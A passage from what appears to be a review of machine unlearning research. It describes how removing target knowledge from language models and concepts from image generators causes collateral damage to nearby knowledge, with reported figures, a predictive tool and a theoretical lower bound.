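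Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search broader topics for harmless questions that an edited model could not answer. Up to 98.7% of the answers to these questions received the lowest rating. Because the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers, this figure doesn't estimate how much knowledge was lost, but it does show that the edited model fails on some questions outside the topics closest to the target.

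An obvious remedy is to add the failed questions to the retain set and repeat the unlearning from the start. Ko and colleagues did this three times with one method. The share of answers to neighbouring questions that got the lowest rating went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%, and each new search found more questions that the model failed. A retain set partly protects what it contains, but the damage can move to other knowledge.

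### Measuring damage by distance, and predicting it

Checking every related subject after an edit takes a lot of work, especially when there are many possible forget sets. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage changes with distance from the target and tried to predict it before any unlearning.

They split Wikipedia articles into passages and grouped these by similarity of meaning, which gave ten clusters. From each cluster they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages. They then defined three levels of knowledge for each forget set:

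- **L1** is the forget set itself, where damage is intended.
- **L2** is other passages from the same cluster.
- **L3** is passages from the other nine clusters.

The researchers unlearned each of the 100 forget sets from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three algorithms. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the forget set less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as bad answers to avoid. UNDIAL trains the model on an altered version of its own predictions. The researchers measured damage by dividing a passage's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

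The average damage decreased from the forget set (L1) to the same cluster (L2) to the other clusters (L3) for both models and all three algorithms. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 respectively. NPO and UNDIAL raised it much less, by factors of 1.05 to 1.65 on the forget set. The version of gradient ascent tested has no term to protect other text, which probably explains most of the difference.

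Perplexity might rise without any loss of facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote a multiple-choice quiz from the passages. They gave it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after gradient ascent.

| | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 |
| L2, same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
| L3, other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 |

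The quiz confirms that the model lost facts at every level and shows that gradient ascent poorly separated the target from everything else. The model still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly, and for every 3 points it lost on them, it lost about 1 point on unrelated subjects. The difference between 3.6 and 2.9 is small, so the quiz is weak evidence that nearby facts suffer more than distant ones. The perplexity results are better evidence for this. Su and colleagues ran the quiz for only one model and one algorithm, and they caution against treating it as a general validation of perplexity.

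To predict the damage, they define a collateral damage ratio for a forget set f and an evaluation set e:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on e) / log(perplexity ratio on f).

A value of 0 means the evaluation set was unharmed, and 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. The formula gives about 0.8 for the same cluster and 0.5 for the others when applied to the average factors for Llama under gradient ascent.

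The predictor estimates ρ from 80 features of the texts, without running the unlearning or using the model's gradients. Some features describe a single set, such as the length and variety of its passages, while others compare the forget set with the evaluation set. Su and colleagues trained three kinds of regression model on nine clusters, leaving out one whole cluster each time for testing, and kept the tenth for a final test.

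The best regression in each case explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ on the left-out clusters, and between 58% and 89% on the tenth. But the choice of regression mattered. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the three regressions explained 26%, 50% and 75% of the variation on the tenth cluster, and someone using the tool in advance wouldn't know which to trust.

The distance between the average embeddings of the two sets was the strongest single predictor of damage, which decreased as the distance grew. Comparisons between the sets predicted damage better than the properties of either set alone. Damage is therefore most likely in subjects close to the forget set, and a developer could use the predictions to decide which of these to test or add to the retain set.

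How well the tool ranks the risks is less clear. Su and colleagues report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, and of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. But in a separate comparison on Llama, which they describe as using the same test procedure, the full predictor reached only 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.59 for UNDIAL, while a predictor that used only the distance and angle between the averages reached 0.43 and 0.60. They do not explain the discrepancy. If the lower figures are right, the tool would still be useful for choosing what to check first, but not for declaring a forget set safe.

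### The same conflict in image generators

For models that turn text into images, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower limit on collateral damage. They consider the internal activations at one layer that lead to pictures of a horse, and call the set of these activations the concept's region. The overlap κ is the share of this region that also belongs to other concepts, such as donkeys. The theorem is

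γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws a horse, and γ is an upper bound on the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts. If κ is above zero, ε and γ cannot both be zero, so an edit that erases the concept perfectly cannot also preserve the other concepts perfectly.

The proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that moving an activation changes the probability of a concept by at most L times the distance moved. The second is that successful erasure moves every activation in the horse region by some minimum amount. Much of the argument depends on the second assumption, which already requires the activation of any donkey prompt in that region to move. An edit that separated horse prompts from donkey prompts in some other way, such as by their words, could avoid the limit. The theorem is also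 only about the movement of activations, and a donkey prompt whose activation has moved may still produce a good donkey.

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five target concepts. No method averaged both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% preservation of neighbouring concepts. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% erasure and 76.4% preservation. STEREO erased 99.8% but preserved only 18.0%, while UCE preserved 88.6% but erased only 80.6%. With STEREO, preservation fell steadily as the estimated overlap (κ) grew, from 32.0% for castles (κ = 0.27) to 1.8% for dogs (κ = 0.89). Four of the five targets are animals with similar overlaps, so this is weak evidence for a precise relation. Five more targets, tested with four methods, showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

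*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also found damage to neighbouring concepts in a broader test of six methods on everyday objects in various colours, sizes and materials. According to one of the paper's automatic classifiers, accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and was lowest for the concepts most similar to the target. For example, erasing "red car" also affected pictures of a red bus.
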